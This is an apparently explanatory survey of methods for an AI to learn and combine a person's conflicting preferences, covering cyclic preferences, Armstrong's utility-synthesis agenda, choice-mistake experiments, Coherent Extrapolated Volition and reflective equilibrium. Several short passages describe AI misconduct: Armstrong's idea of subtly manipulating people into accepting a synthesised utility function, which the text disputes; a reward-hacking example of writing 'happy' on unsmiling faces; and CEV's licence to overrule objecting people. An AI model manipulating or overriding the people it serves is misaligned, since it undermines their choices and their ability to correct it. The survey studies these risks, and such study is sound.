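These add up to 1.5, so at least one alternative wins half the time or more. To stop any of them from winning more than half the time, the AI has to make all three exactly one half, and the only solution is an equal mixture, with e, r and t each one third.

The mixture is less appealing in other cases. On the 20 evenings, the person chose exercise over reading in 90% of comparisons, always chose reading over television, and chose television over exercise the only time they compared the two. The solution is to plan exercise on 5 evenings out of 14, reading on 5 and television on 4. The AI would therefore turn on the television about 29% of the time because of a single choice. If the person had also chosen exercise over television once, always exercising would be a solution. An AI that used this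 method would have to account for how few comparisons it had seen.

It is also unclear why an assistant should use a policy that no alternative beats. The idea comes from games against an opponent, and the assistant doesn't have one. The guarantee applies only on average, so every evening, someone whose preferences really were cyclic would still prefer another activity to the one chosen. A mixture makes more sense for people who want some variety, like the laboratory participants who paid to let a coin decide.

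*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) avoids randomness by letting the players move in turn. A Leader proposes an answer, then a Follower sees it and proposes one the person is likely to prefer. The Leader's best choice is therefore the answer with the highest win rate against its strongest rival. On the 20 evenings, that is reading, which won 10% of its comparisons with exercise, whereas exercise never beat television and television never beat reading. If the person kept asking for something else, the Follower would offer exercise, then television, then reading again.

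Three offers therefore cover every member of the cycle, while three random draws from an equal mixture do so only 22% of the time.

Learning a cyclic model well enough to act on it can require a lot of data. Lee and colleagues study training that penalizes a policy for straying from a reference policy or for being too predictable. They prove that the policy's shortfall from the guaranteed one half is then at most proportional to the square of the error in the preference model, so small errors have little effect. However, for one of their two learning methods, the upper bound on the total shortfall during training grows with the fourth power of the number of features that describe each option, so doubling the features multiplies the bound by 16. The actual shortfall could be much smaller.

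### Where the cycles in the experiments come from

Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when no individual's preferences do. Pásztor and colleagues illustrate this with three groups of raters, who rank the answers A, B and C in the same three ways as the person with three moods. The majority preferences form a cycle whenever each group makes up less than half of the raters.

For a user whose group ranks A first, A is the best answer, but an equal mixture would provide it only a third of the time. This user could ask the Follower for alternatives until A appeared. In experiments with language models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, Pásztor and colleagues found that the Follower's answers consistently beat those of models trained with a reward model or with Nash learning. The Leader did about as well as the Nash-trained model. The Follower also improved answers from models it hadn't trained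 with.

The cycles in one of Huang and colleagues' tests are artificial. They took four answers to each question from a dataset with ratings on several criteria, and used the ratings to construct preferences in which three answers form a cycle and the fourth beats them all. Their hybrid model learned this full pattern faster and more accurately than the general preference model did. The result shows that the hybrid can represent such preferences, but it isn't evidence that people have them.

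They also trained preference models on 80,000 pooled comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the correct answer from four. The hybrid led by small margins. With Gemma-2B, a small language model, it scored 57.63%, compared with 56.40% for the general preference model and 55.93% for Bradley-Terry. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 70.95%, 70.08% and 70.10%. Removing one of the hybrid's design constraints raised another Llama version from 70.67% to 71.25%, above the complete model's best score.

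Huang and colleagues emphasize the part of the benchmark where several answers are equally valid. With Llama, the hybrid scored 74.51% on this part and both rivals scored 73.53%. All the scores on this part are multiples of 1/102, which suggests that the hybrid led by one question. Because the benchmark has correct answers, a higher score on it isn't evidence that people's preferences form cycles.

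The differences were larger between chatbots trained with these models. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the chatbot trained with the hybrid won 46.8% of its comparisons, compared with 40.9% for the one trained with Bradley-Terry. But the first chatbot was also trained with a new method, which relies on the ordinary scores at first and gradually brings in the cyclic part. GPT models judged the answers, so the result doesn't show directly what people would prefer.

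No cycle appeared in any one person's preferences in these experiments. For the three groups of raters, as for the person with three moods, an AI does better to keep the rankings separate and find out which one applies. If someone really held the cycle and every change cost something, a Follower that kept improving on its last suggestion would repeat the stamp collector's trades.

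## Combining weighted partial preferences into one utility function

Armstrong's 2019 agenda is a plan for turning one person's conflicting preferences into a single utility function while discarding as few of them as possible. The AI weights each preference and adds them together, so an outweighed preference still influences the result. Because behaviour alone can't show what someone wants, the AI looks for preferences in the mental models people use to compare situations, rather than in the choice data used so far.

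### Finding partial preferences

A partial preference is a comparison that someone makes within a small mental model, where one thing varies and the rest stays fixed. Stuart Armstrong gives the example "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)." In the Future of Life Institute's 2019 podcast interview *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes someone who would like to bring a friend to the cinema. Their model contains the film, themselves and the friend's presence or absence, and almost everything else in the universe could change without affecting the comparison. Each partial preference has a weight that measures how strongly the person feels about it.

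Armstrong acknowledges that treating these comparisons as what the person wants is a normative assumption. He defends it by pointing out that people can misstate their preferences or choose badly, but when they knowingly lie about what they want, their words differ from their internal models.

Keeping the rest fixed makes sense only for situations that are fairly similar. *Toy model piece #4*, one of Armstrong's follow-up posts, compares an idyllic village, a human population confined to Earth and a civilisation spread across the stars. A normal population for the interstellar civilisation makes no sense for a village. An AI therefore can't describe all three with one list of independent variables and apply "more people would be better" to each.

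A person has only a few of these models in mind at any moment. The AI can fill the gaps with what Armstrong calls one-step hypotheticals, questions that briefly describe a situation and ask for a reaction. They have to be short so that they don't steer the person. A preference such as "if I hear a convincing argument for X, I want to prefer X" can also leave the person open to being steered. Armstrong would count it only if a small amount of information, unlikely to manipulate the person, can meet its condition.

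Even a short question can set off a long chain of reasoning. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives the example of the Notre-Dame fire, which threatened a relic said to be part of the True Cross. If asked whether ten firefighters should save it despite a 10% chance that all of them would die, someone might combine their views on lives, relics and the risks firefighters accept. Armstrong wants the AI to distinguish such composite answers from simple preferences, which come from a single model.

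### Extending them to new situations

The AI has to know what a person's idea of "rich" refers to before it can use their preference about being rich. This is the symbol grounding problem, and Armstrong proposes to solve it by testing predictions. If a pattern of brain activity represents rabbits, it should help predict that a rabbit is nearby or that the person is about to mention one. If a pattern that supposedly represents hunger doesn't predict eating, the interpretation is wrong.

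The AI then groups similar preferences and extends each group to all situations. A fear of being mugged might become a general aversion to pain, violence and theft. Some preferences don't extend well, such as one for "natural" products in a world with very different technology. There, the AI could fall back on what the person associates with the word, such as being healthy, traditional and non-polluting. It would also correct preferences that rest on false beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they wrongly think it would make them happy and respected, the AI would keep their wishes for happiness and respect but steer them away from the date.

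Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophical problems in AI alignment, objected to Armstrong's suggestion that standard machine learning could already extend partial preferences to every possible world. Dai values positive conscious experiences but has no way to determine whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. An AI would need a way to determine this before it could extend his preference, and grouping similar preferences doesn't provide one. People seem to approach such questions by doing philosophy, so Dai would try to understand how they do it and then teach an AI to do the same.

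Armstrong agreed that machine learning couldn't do the task yet, but replied that the problem is one of symbol grounding. This moves the difficulty to an earlier step without removing it. We can test an interpretation of "rabbit" by checking whether a rabbit is there, but we have no comparable check for whether an unfamiliar system is conscious.

Armstrong also considers undefined preferences harder to deal with than contradictory ones. For example, an elected leader may start to act in ways that partly resemble tyranny, which people think they should resist, and partly resemble ordinary democratic politics, which they think they should put up with. Someone who has never considered such a mixture may have no preference about it, and the view they form may depend on which facts they hear first.

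### Scaling, weighting and adding

Multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change the preferences it represents, so the AI must put the scores for different preferences on a common scale before adding them. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he was using mean-max normalisation, which gives the best possible outcome a score of 1 and the average outcome a score of 0. He had found several acceptable ways to normalise, but none had all the formal properties one would want.

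The AI then multiplies each score by the preference's weight. By default, it adds up the weighted scores for preferences about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow. Armstrong expects this to settle most conflicts because people's preferences are rarely exact opposites. For instance, an altruist with murderous tendencies could combine charity work with aggressive online games.

He treats preferences about one's own identity, such as wanting to believe only what is true, as more fragile. He suggests combining them with a smooth minimum, which depends mainly on the lowest score, so sacrificing any one of them greatly lowers the combined score.

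Suppose someone wants fewer people in their town to go hungry and also wants to be a person who helps others directly. They could work overtime and donate the money (option P) or spend their weekends serving meals at a food bank (option Q).

| | Less hunger (world) | Helping directly (identity) | Sum | Minimum | Sum with 1.5 times the identity weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: overtime and donations | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.05 |
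| Q: weekends at the food bank | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.10 |

A plain sum picks P and the minimum picks Q. A smooth minimum can pick either, depending on how smooth it is. One common formula for combining two scores x and y is

−(1/λ) · ln(exp(−λx) + exp(−λy))

This ranks options by their average score when λ is small and by their minimum score when λ is large. With these scores, the choice switches from P to Q when λ is about 0.64.

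The person may also have a meta-preference, such as wanting to care more about helping directly. If this raises the identity weight by half, Q has the higher total. The two options tie when the weight is 4/3 of its original value, because Q's lead on identity then grows from 0.3 to 0.4, which equals P's lead on hunger.

Changing the scale can have the same effect. Suppose 1 is the best possible score on both preferences, but the average outcome scores 0.4 on hunger and 0.6 on identity. Mean-max normalisation subtracts the average from each score, then divides the hunger scores by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the identity scores by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. A point on identity now counts 1.5 times as much as a point on hunger, so Q has the higher sum even without the meta-preference. The designers' decision about which outcomes to include in the average could therefore determine whether the AI chooses Q.

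### Why simple addition fails

In September 2019, Armstrong pointed out in *Toy model piece 5* that adding normalised preferences can rank options in the wrong order even when the preferences don't conflict. Suppose someone prefers A to B, A to C, B to C, B to D and B to E, all with a weight of 1. If each preference adds ½ to the better option's score and subtracts ½ from the worse one's, A and B both score 1, although the person prefers A to B. If they also preferred B to some option F, B would score higher than A because it is in more comparisons.

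Armstrong's replacement treats each weight w as the gap that the preference "wants" between the two utilities. The AI chooses the utility function U that minimises

Σ w · (w − (U(better) − U(worse)))²

The weight appears twice because Armstrong assumes that when people only slightly prefer one option, they also don't care much whether the AI gets the order right. In the example, A now leads B by 2/3 and C by 4/3. The lead over C is a compromise between the gap of 1 from the direct preference for A over C and the gap of 2 from the two preferences that pass through B.

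This is a weighted version of the least-squares idea behind HodgeRank, and it has a similar drawback when preferences conflict. For the earlier person who prefers A to B by 2 points, B to C by 5 and C to A by 1, it still places B about 0.35 above A. Armstrong's new method fixes his example but doesn't guarantee that the result will agree with a direct comparison.

The method also needs a rule for comparing options that no chain of comparisons connects. Armstrong gives each connected group of options the same average utility, which makes the result depend on how finely the AI divides up the possibilities. A reader of *Toy model piece 1*, which describes an earlier version, gave an example with one group of four worlds and another of three. The best world in the larger group scored 3, and the best in the smaller group scored 2. Adding two near-copies of the smaller group's worst world, each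 different by a single atom, raised the score of that group's best world to 4, above the other group's best.

Armstrong replied that all preferences within one mental model have the same weight, so a model can't include these trivial ones. The later method allows different weights, but it still equalises the averages, so enough near-copies can change the order there too.

### Letting meta-preferences change the weights

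A meta-preference can increase or reduce the weight of other preferences. Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019) gives the example of an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. The robot prefers a cube in the right bin to one in the wrong bin with a weight of 20. It also prefers the right bin to the floor, and the floor to the wrong bin, each with a weight of 12. The least-squares method gives a cube a utility of 10.46 in the right bin, 0 on the floor and −10.46 in the wrong bin. For eggs, each weight is 3 lower, and the utilities for the right and wrong bins are 8.60 and −8.60.

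The robot also has a meta-preference, with a weight of 1, that its preferences about cubes and eggs should be symmetric. This lowers each cube weight by 1 and raises each egg weight by 1. Recalculating gives about 9.84 for cubes and 9.22 for eggs, which are closer but still unequal. A meta-preference with a weight of 1.5 would have made them equal.

Another meta-preference, with a weight of 2, is that only preferences involving the bins should matter. That is enough to remove the robot's preferences about objects on a conveyor belt, which have weights of 2 and 1, because meta-preferences act on the weights and not on the resulting utilities. Armstrong notes that this may seem surprising, since the removed preferences had produced a penalty as large as 4.44 for letting a cube leave the room.

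The removal is also in tension with *Synthesising divergent preferences*, where Armstrong is very reluctant to discard a preference completely. He would rather keep it in a very weak form, because a weak preference has little effect on most decisions and because most imagined AI catastrophes involve overly simple utility functions.

Without some restriction, meta-preferences could form loops. "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple preference, so it could keep increasing its own weight. "I want complexity in my values" is also simple, so it could reduce its own weight. Armstrong prevents this by ordering meta-preferences so that each can refer only to those below it. A higher position doesn't make a preference stronger, so a vague wish to live by a formal code need not overrule a strong love for a particular person.

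People can also have preferences about how their preferences are combined. Many would give long-term goals more weight than short-term ones, which would favour staying thin over eating a slice of cake. The AI first combines these preferences about combining by the default method, then uses the result to adjust how it combines everything else. In the robot's case, one such preference is to reduce each weight by the amount the robot's answers vary when the question is repeated. How far this changes the result depends on the weight of the default method, which the designers have to choose.

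The AI could also ask the person to settle a conflict. Someone might think that any world would be better if people smiled more, but find it creepy if almost everyone smiled all the time. *Toy model piece 2* uses this example and recommends resolving it through meta-preferences. *Toy model 6* suggests explaining the contradiction and asking the person for a verdict, putting the question in several ways. If the person usually gives the same answer after hearing most of the relevant arguments, that answer is a strong candidate for what they want. If small changes in wording or order change the answer, the AI should treat the preference as weak.

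### Why Armstrong wants a utility function

Armstrong's main reason for constructing a utility function is stability. Someone with cyclic preferences may stop trading once they notice the circle, as the stamp collector might, but where they stop depends on the order of the offers. Armstrong expects that as people become better able to modify their own minds, similar pressures will push them towards consistent preferences. He thinks this has already happened to some investment bankers, who deal with money all day. He would rather choose the utility function deliberately than leave it to chance. Designers can also transfer utility functions between agents or situations more easily than other kinds of goal.

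Armstrong wants the result to be adequate rather than elegant, because pursuing elegance could sacrifice things people really want. The details of the method then shouldn't matter much. Suppose someone cares equally about the total and the average well-being of a population. An AI that weighted these 45 to 55 might create a very different world from one that weighted them 50 to 50, but he thinks the person should find both worlds about equally good once the AI has included all their other preferences. If a small change in the method led to disaster, he would conclude that the whole approach had gone wrong.

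Critics question whether preferences should be combined into a utility function. One reader of the agenda agreed that some formal way of combining them is necessary, but gave the example of a robot that should let people correct it. Letting people correct it is a property of how the robot makes decisions, so designers would have to translate it twice to express it as a utility function over states of the world, and each translation could introduce errors. A commenter on *A theory of human values* also doubted that an AI should force someone's preferences into a utility function if that person has no meta-preference for having one.

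Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that utility functions do not account for the possibility that some values are incommensurable, and they dispute that rationality requires people or AI systems to maximise expected utility. A weighted sum would give Sartre's student an exchange rate between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, although he may not have one. *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (2025) notes that weighted sums restrict what kinds of features a model can use, but that Pareto models, an alternative, leave some options unranked, as do the sets of utility functions described earlier.

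Armstrong replies that a utility function can be as complicated as necessary. It can even represent strict rule-following, by assigning 1 to obeying every rule and 0 to breaking any. The other goal structures he knows of seem to him ad hoc, poorly defined or incomplete.

This answers the objection that utility functions are too simple, but it weakens the argument from stability. If a utility function can represent almost any behaviour, including choices that depend on the order of offers, then having one doesn't by itself prevent the drift that worries him. An assistant can also avoid being led to a worse outcome without ranking every option, as long as it remembers the ones it has turned down. The reply doesn't help Sartre's student either, because the AI would still have to invent an exchange rate between his conflicting preferences.

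### Preferences that exist only in a model

Charlie Steiner, a commenter who was working on similar ideas, argued that an AI has no "actual preferences" to check itself against. In his view, the utility function exists in the AI's model of the person, not in the person, so designers should try to model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong largely accepts this, and says it is one reason he speaks of synthesising a utility function rather than learning one.

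Steiner thinks the hard part is getting the AI to describe people at the right level. An AI trained only to predict behaviour would tend to describe them in finer physical detail, while people think in broader terms such as "healthy". Using a description of someone's organs may lead to the same recommendations today as using the word "healthy", but the recommendations could differ on whether to replace those organs with machines. Another reader responded that developers will have to solve the general problem of extending concepts to new cases anyway, and that an AI could ask people about cases where its interpretations conflict. Steiner doubted that people's answers would be reliable in very unfamiliar cases.

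He also doubted that people are good judges of how to combine their own preferences, since they often endorse principles that would be disastrous if an AI followed them. He thought the agenda relied on too many hand-designed parts. In image recognition, large models with a lot of computing power eventually did better than systems built from human insights, a pattern the computer scientist Rich Sutton called "the bitter lesson".

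When asked about the bitter lesson in the interview, Armstrong replied that image recognition researchers can compare a system's output with the right answer. A synthesised utility function has no right answer to be compared with, so more data can't show that an AI has oversimplified someone's values, and designers have to build in safeguards against oversimplification. This is a good reason not to rely on data alone, but the lack of a right answer also makes it hard to check whether the safeguards are correct.

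### People who reject the result

Armstrong expects most people to reject a utility function that an AI presents as their true preferences, whatever it contains, because they don't want someone else to decide their values. He considers this meta-preference perfectly reasonable but has no way to include it, because a person who rejects the result of any synthesis would also reject one that took this preference into account. He compares the preference to a Gödel statement, a mathematical sentence that refers to its own unprovability.

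As one solution, he considers having the AI propose a first version and then refine it with the person. He also suggests that if we were confident the function was safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate the person into accepting it. A reader asked why the AI shouldn't let people change the function instead, since anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less. Letting people change it seems better, because manipulation would override the preference that caused the problem and would require a confidence in the function that would be hard to justify.

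Other preferences also refer to themselves, such as "All simple meta-preferences should be penalised", which is itself a simple meta-preference. The ordering rule avoids the loop only by not letting the preference apply to itself, which leaves out part of what the person said. Armstrong thinks the formal paradoxes are probably solvable, but lists self-referring preferences among the agenda's open problems.

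Armstrong is also unsure how to accommodate people's wish to keep improving morally. Someone with a fixed utility function can still learn facts and skills, but he admits this doesn't capture everything people mean by moral growth. If the function can change, designers need some way to tell improvement from random drift. He prefers to stay close to the person's present preferences rather than seek reflective equilibrium, in which someone revises their views until they all fit together.

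### What has been tested

When he published the agenda, Armstrong gave this route to safe AI at least a 10% chance of success, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would be very useful for other methods. Nobody seems to have carried out the whole procedure on a real person. The sorting robot is a hypothetical example. Armstrong couldn't find a good real machine learning agent with several overlapping and slightly contradictory models, so he made up the robot's preferences and assumed that machine learning would correctly group similar questions and ignore unimportant differences in wording. The example shows that the calculation produces an answer, but it doesn't test whether an AI could find or ground anyone's preferences, which he considers the most important part of the agenda.

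In January 2020, he tried a rough version by hand, ranking the Star Wars films. He began with a few clear comparisons, compared other films on criteria such as characters and emotional arcs, and then removed the cycles. The ranking hadn't existed in his head beforehand, and he thought it would have been substantially different in another mood, which he took as support for his view that preference rankings are constructed. But he couldn't tell whether some of his reasons, such as wanting to show that *Revenge of the Sith* wasn't a bad film, were meta-preferences or ordinary preferences. The procedure treats the two differently, so it needs a clearer distinction between them.

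Armstrong later worked on concept extrapolation, or how to extend a concept when an AI's understanding of the world changes. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, he describes a benchmark with images of faces. In the training images, smiling faces have the word "happy" written on them and the others have "sad", so an AI can't tell whether its reward depends on the expression or the word. If it later becomes able to change the words, it could earn reward by writing "happy" on an unsmiling face. The benchmark tests whether an AI can produce several candidates for what its reward might mean when it finds that expressions and words no longer match.

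An even simpler task uses images of two handwritten digits, one above the other, that are either both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the upper and the lower digit, but an AI could classify the images using any curve in either digit. New unlabeled images can show which features matter. If some contain a zero above a one, the AI learns that the two digits can vary separately.

This work addresses the step that Dai questioned, and Armstrong believes it could also help with symbol grounding. An AI trained on videos of happy people might conclude that it should fill the universe with such videos, which would fit its training perfectly. But an AI with a good model of the world should also find the hypothesis that the videos are about real people being happy. Armstrong said he hadn't proved this. The experiments had covered only image classification, although his group planned to extend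 them to reinforcement learning. An AI that produces several interpretations must also still work out which one the person wants.

*Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a related problem. It reconstructs a reward function from an expert's comparisons in simulated environments and varies how rational the expert is. It also tries to recover the policies with the best available trade-offs between several goals. These are useful tests of learning from inconsistent comparisons, but the method starts with the comparisons and doesn't try to identify the mental models behind them.

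## Asking what the person would conclude on reflection

In Armstrong's plan, the AI mostly reconciles a person's preferences itself. An AI could instead point out a contradiction and let the person decide what to change. If they lack the time or knowledge to decide, the AI could try to predict what they would conclude after much longer thought. In both versions, a choice counts as a mistake if the person would take it back on reflection, so designers don't have to list mistakes in advance. They still have to decide what counts as good reflection.

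### Showing people their own contradictions

*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) studied what people do with a contradiction once they see it. In the experiment, 110 people, mostly undergraduates, chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30.

Participants in the experiment first considered six rules of consistency. One was transitivity, which says that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C. Another was that someone who picks a lottery from a set of three should still pick it when one of the other two is removed. Participants endorsed a rule by letting it make a later choice for them. Between 82 and 90% endorsed each rule. Some people might agree to any rule an experimenter offers, so participants also saw the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A". Only about 11% endorsed these.

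Participants then made 33 choices that the researchers had selected because they expected people to break the rules. Participants broke a rule 30% of the time if they had endorsed it and 24% of the time if they hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Finally, participants saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had endorsed. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

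| Conflicts with | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules (468 conflicts) | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Transitivity alone (41) | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| The opposite rules (124) | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck count a choice as a mistake if the person revises it to fit the rule. By that definition, almost half of the violations were mistakes. They think fatigue explains some of the conflicts that people left unresolved. In a version with more conflicts to review, participants left 33% unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. An assistant that asked about every contradiction it found would probably get worse answers as it went on.

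The researchers also ran a shorter online study with 500 people. It tested only the independence rule, which says that if someone prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with a third lottery in the same proportions shouldn't change that preference. In 31% of conflicts, participants changed their choices to fit the rule, and in 24% they dropped the rule. For the opposite rule, the figures were 31% and 22%. The online participants therefore adjusted their choices to an absurd rule as readily as to a sensible one, perhaps because they paid less attention or understood less.

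People who scored below average on a test of whether they check their intuitive answers changed their choices to fit the independence rule about twice as often as they dropped the rule, while people who scored above average did both about equally often. So people who change their choices to fit a rule haven't necessarily thought carefully about it.

### Asking in a different way

Later experiments differ on how many violations people regard as mistakes. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They confirmed that people want to follow the rules, but found that people regard violations as mistakes for only two of the six, transitivity and the rule about removing an option. They suggest the other rules may be too complex for people to recognise a violation even when someone points it out.

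Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, argue that the original design favoured the rules. The absurd opposites may have made the real rules look more attractive, and only people who had endorsed a rule got the chance to reconsider it. The display also hid reasons someone might have for breaking a rule. One of their choices illustrates such a reason:

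| Probability | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. Under a standard rule, the first is therefore the better choice. But choosing it carries a 20% chance of winning nothing when the second would have paid €30, and a person might choose the second to avoid that regret.

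Herweg and colleagues left out the absurd rules, called the real ones "choice assistants", and let everyone reconsider all their choices about a rule together. Endorsement fell to between 40% and 83%. The experiment produced 948 results, one for each of 237 participants on each of four rules. About a quarter were violations with a clear interpretation. In roughly 70% of these, the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it, which the researchers count as intentional. The rest were mistakes. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for transitivity too, contrary to what the other two experiments suggest.

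People might well want to break the rule in these choices, so the 70% may not apply to ordinary decisions. But the results were similar when a different display made the regret less obvious, so it isn't clear which design change mattered most.

The claim that people become more consistent when they reconsider is less disputed. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball showed 596 students where their hypothetical choices about investing for retirement conflicted. On average, their revised choices fitted almost all the rules of consistent choice better.

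### From lotteries to deeper values

The lottery experiments are only weak evidence of how people would resolve conflicts between deeper values. The rules restrict how choices fit together, not what someone should want. The buyer of Christmas ornaments could become consistent by reversing any one of her three preferences, and each reversal would give a different ranking. Her wish to be transitive therefore wouldn't be enough for an AI to determine which box to buy.

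The original experiment also didn't let participants answer that they had no preference, so it provides no evidence about what people do when their preferences are undefined. Sartre's student isn't breaking any of these rules, and either of his options would satisfy them all.

However, the experiments do suggest that an assistant shouldn't always enforce a general principle that a person endorses. In more than a third of the conflicts in the original experiment, people kept both the principle and the choice that broke it. Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge that in these cases it isn't obvious whether the principle or the choice is the mistake. An assistant that always enforced the principle would be deciding that for the person.

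### What a better-informed person would want

A person can resolve a contradiction only with what they know now. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, wanted an AI to consider what the person would choose if they knew more. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is box A but his "volition" is box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

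The full proposal extends this to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It covers all of humanity and has the AI act where people's extrapolated wishes agree, but the extrapolation starts with individuals.

In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI looks inside Fred's mind and finds that his real reason is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it. But a Fred with more hatred might approve of it, so the result depends on which change counts as an improvement. Yudkowsky relies on Fred's own wish to hate less, which is a meta-preference. For someone without such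 a wish, the AI would need another source for its standard of improvement.

Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation can run into trouble:

- **Spread** means that the AI can't predict a single answer. For example, there may be a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow.
- **Muddle** means that the person contradicts themselves. They wouldn't want the banana if they got it, but would complain if they didn't.
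- **Distance** measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. They would readily agree with a short-distance result. They would need long education and argument to accept a medium-distance one, and couldn't understand a long-distance one at all.

The person who always regrets watching television is only a short distance from preferring exercise. The person with three moods is an example of spread, because their ranking tomorrow will depend on their mood. A firm cycle of preferences is an example of muddle, because whatever the person gets, they would prefer something else.

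All three reduce what the AI may do, and they limit positive action more than prevention. Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone's distant future self would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons the person can't understand today. Yudkowsky thinks this may not justify filling their life with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. By this standard, an assistant that predicts a couple would break up after years of deliberation shouldn't book them a horrible holiday to cause the breakup.

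These measures have no units or thresholds, and Yudkowsky calls them ad hoc. He is also ambivalent about how much a person's objection should count. Between friends, he thinks Fred's disagreement settles the matter once Fred has heard the argument. But he doesn't think a powerful AI would be helping Fred if it explained that his wish was dangerous and then granted it anyway. This gives the AI a reason to overrule someone who objects, which is safe only if the extrapolation is right. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* accordingly reserves the proposal for designers who are extremely confident that they can align a very advanced AI with complicated goals.

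### A formal model of reflection

Yudkowsky leaves the extrapolation procedure unspecified, calling it "something complicated". One candidate for part of it is reflective equilibrium, a method from philosophy in which a person adjusts their particular judgements and general principles until they fit each other. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns this method into a procedure that a computer can run.

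The model starts with a fixed list of sentences about a topic and the logical relations between them. A person's commitments C are the sentences they accept, and a theory T is a consistent set of principles taken from the same list. The model scores each combination of commitments and theory against the person's original commitments C₀:

Z(C, T | C₀) = α_A · Account(C, T) + α_S · Systematicity(T) + α_F · Faithfulness(C | C₀)

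Account is high when the theory implies what the person accepts and nothing else. Systematicity is high when a few principles have many implications. Faithfulness falls when the person denies or drops an original commitment, but not when they add new ones. The weights on these three measures add up to 1.

The procedure first keeps the commitments fixed and picks the theory with the highest score, then keeps the theory fixed and picks the commitments with the highest score. It repeats these two steps until neither changes anything.

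Suppose someone thinks they must keep promises to their sister, their friend and their boss, but may break a promise to a stranger. They consider two theories. The first has one principle, "keep every promise", and the second has two, "keep promises to people you know" and "you may break promises to strangers". Beisbart and colleagues use more elaborate measures, but three simple ones can show the trade-off. Let account be the share of the four cases on which the theory and the person's commitments agree, systematicity be 1 divided by the number of principles, and faithfulness be the share of the original views the person still holds.

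| | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Z with weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all four views, two principles | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Keep all four views, one principle | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Give up the exception, one principle | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.925 | 0.875 |

With the first set of weights, the procedure picks the single principle, then gives up the exception for strangers to match that principle. With the second set, which puts more weight on faithfulness, it picks the two principles and keeps the exception. Giving up the exception lowers the score by a quarter of the faithfulness weight and raises it by half of the systematicity weight, so the third row scores higher than the first whenever α_S is more than half of α_F.

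The weights are a normative assumption, because the model doesn't determine what they should be. Designers can at least test how much the result depends on them. Beisbart and colleagues prove that if several sets of weights lead to the same best result, every mixture of those weights does too.

The model also tends to fill gaps in the person's views. Account falls when the theory implies something the person has no view about, and adding the missing view does not reduce faithfulness. If the person had never thought about promises to strangers, the principle "keep every promise" would imply that those promises should be kept too, and the model would tend to add that view. This is useful if the person's view was only unknown, but if it was undefined, the added view comes only from the model.

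### Different routes, different conclusions

Every run of the procedure eventually stops, because the list allows only finitely many combinations and no step lowers the score. But it can stop at a combination that isn't the best. With weights of 0.6 for account, 0.25 for systematicity and 0.15 for faithfulness, two principles score 0.875 in the first step and one principle scores 0.85, so the procedure picks two principles and stops there. Giving up the exception and adopting the single principle would score about 0.96, but the procedure would have to change the theory and the commitments at the same time to get there.

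If the same person had started from "keep every promise" and reconsidered their views first, they would have given up the exception and stopped at 0.96. Their views and the weights are the same in both cases, and only the order of reflection differs.

Beisbart and colleagues' first simulations used seven sentences and four sets of starting commitments. They found the results plausible and concluded that adjusting commitments and theory to each other can improve someone's commitments. They leave open when the procedure reaches a full equilibrium, a state with the highest possible score in which the theory implies exactly what the person accepts.

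Simulations by other philosophers suggest that people who start from different views often won't converge. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) used a different model, in which every member of a community was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and constrained the members' deliberation in many ways. The community still rarely settled on a small number of equilibria. These results are about groups, but they should worry anyone who wants to extrapolate the conclusions of a single person whose starting point changes with their mood.

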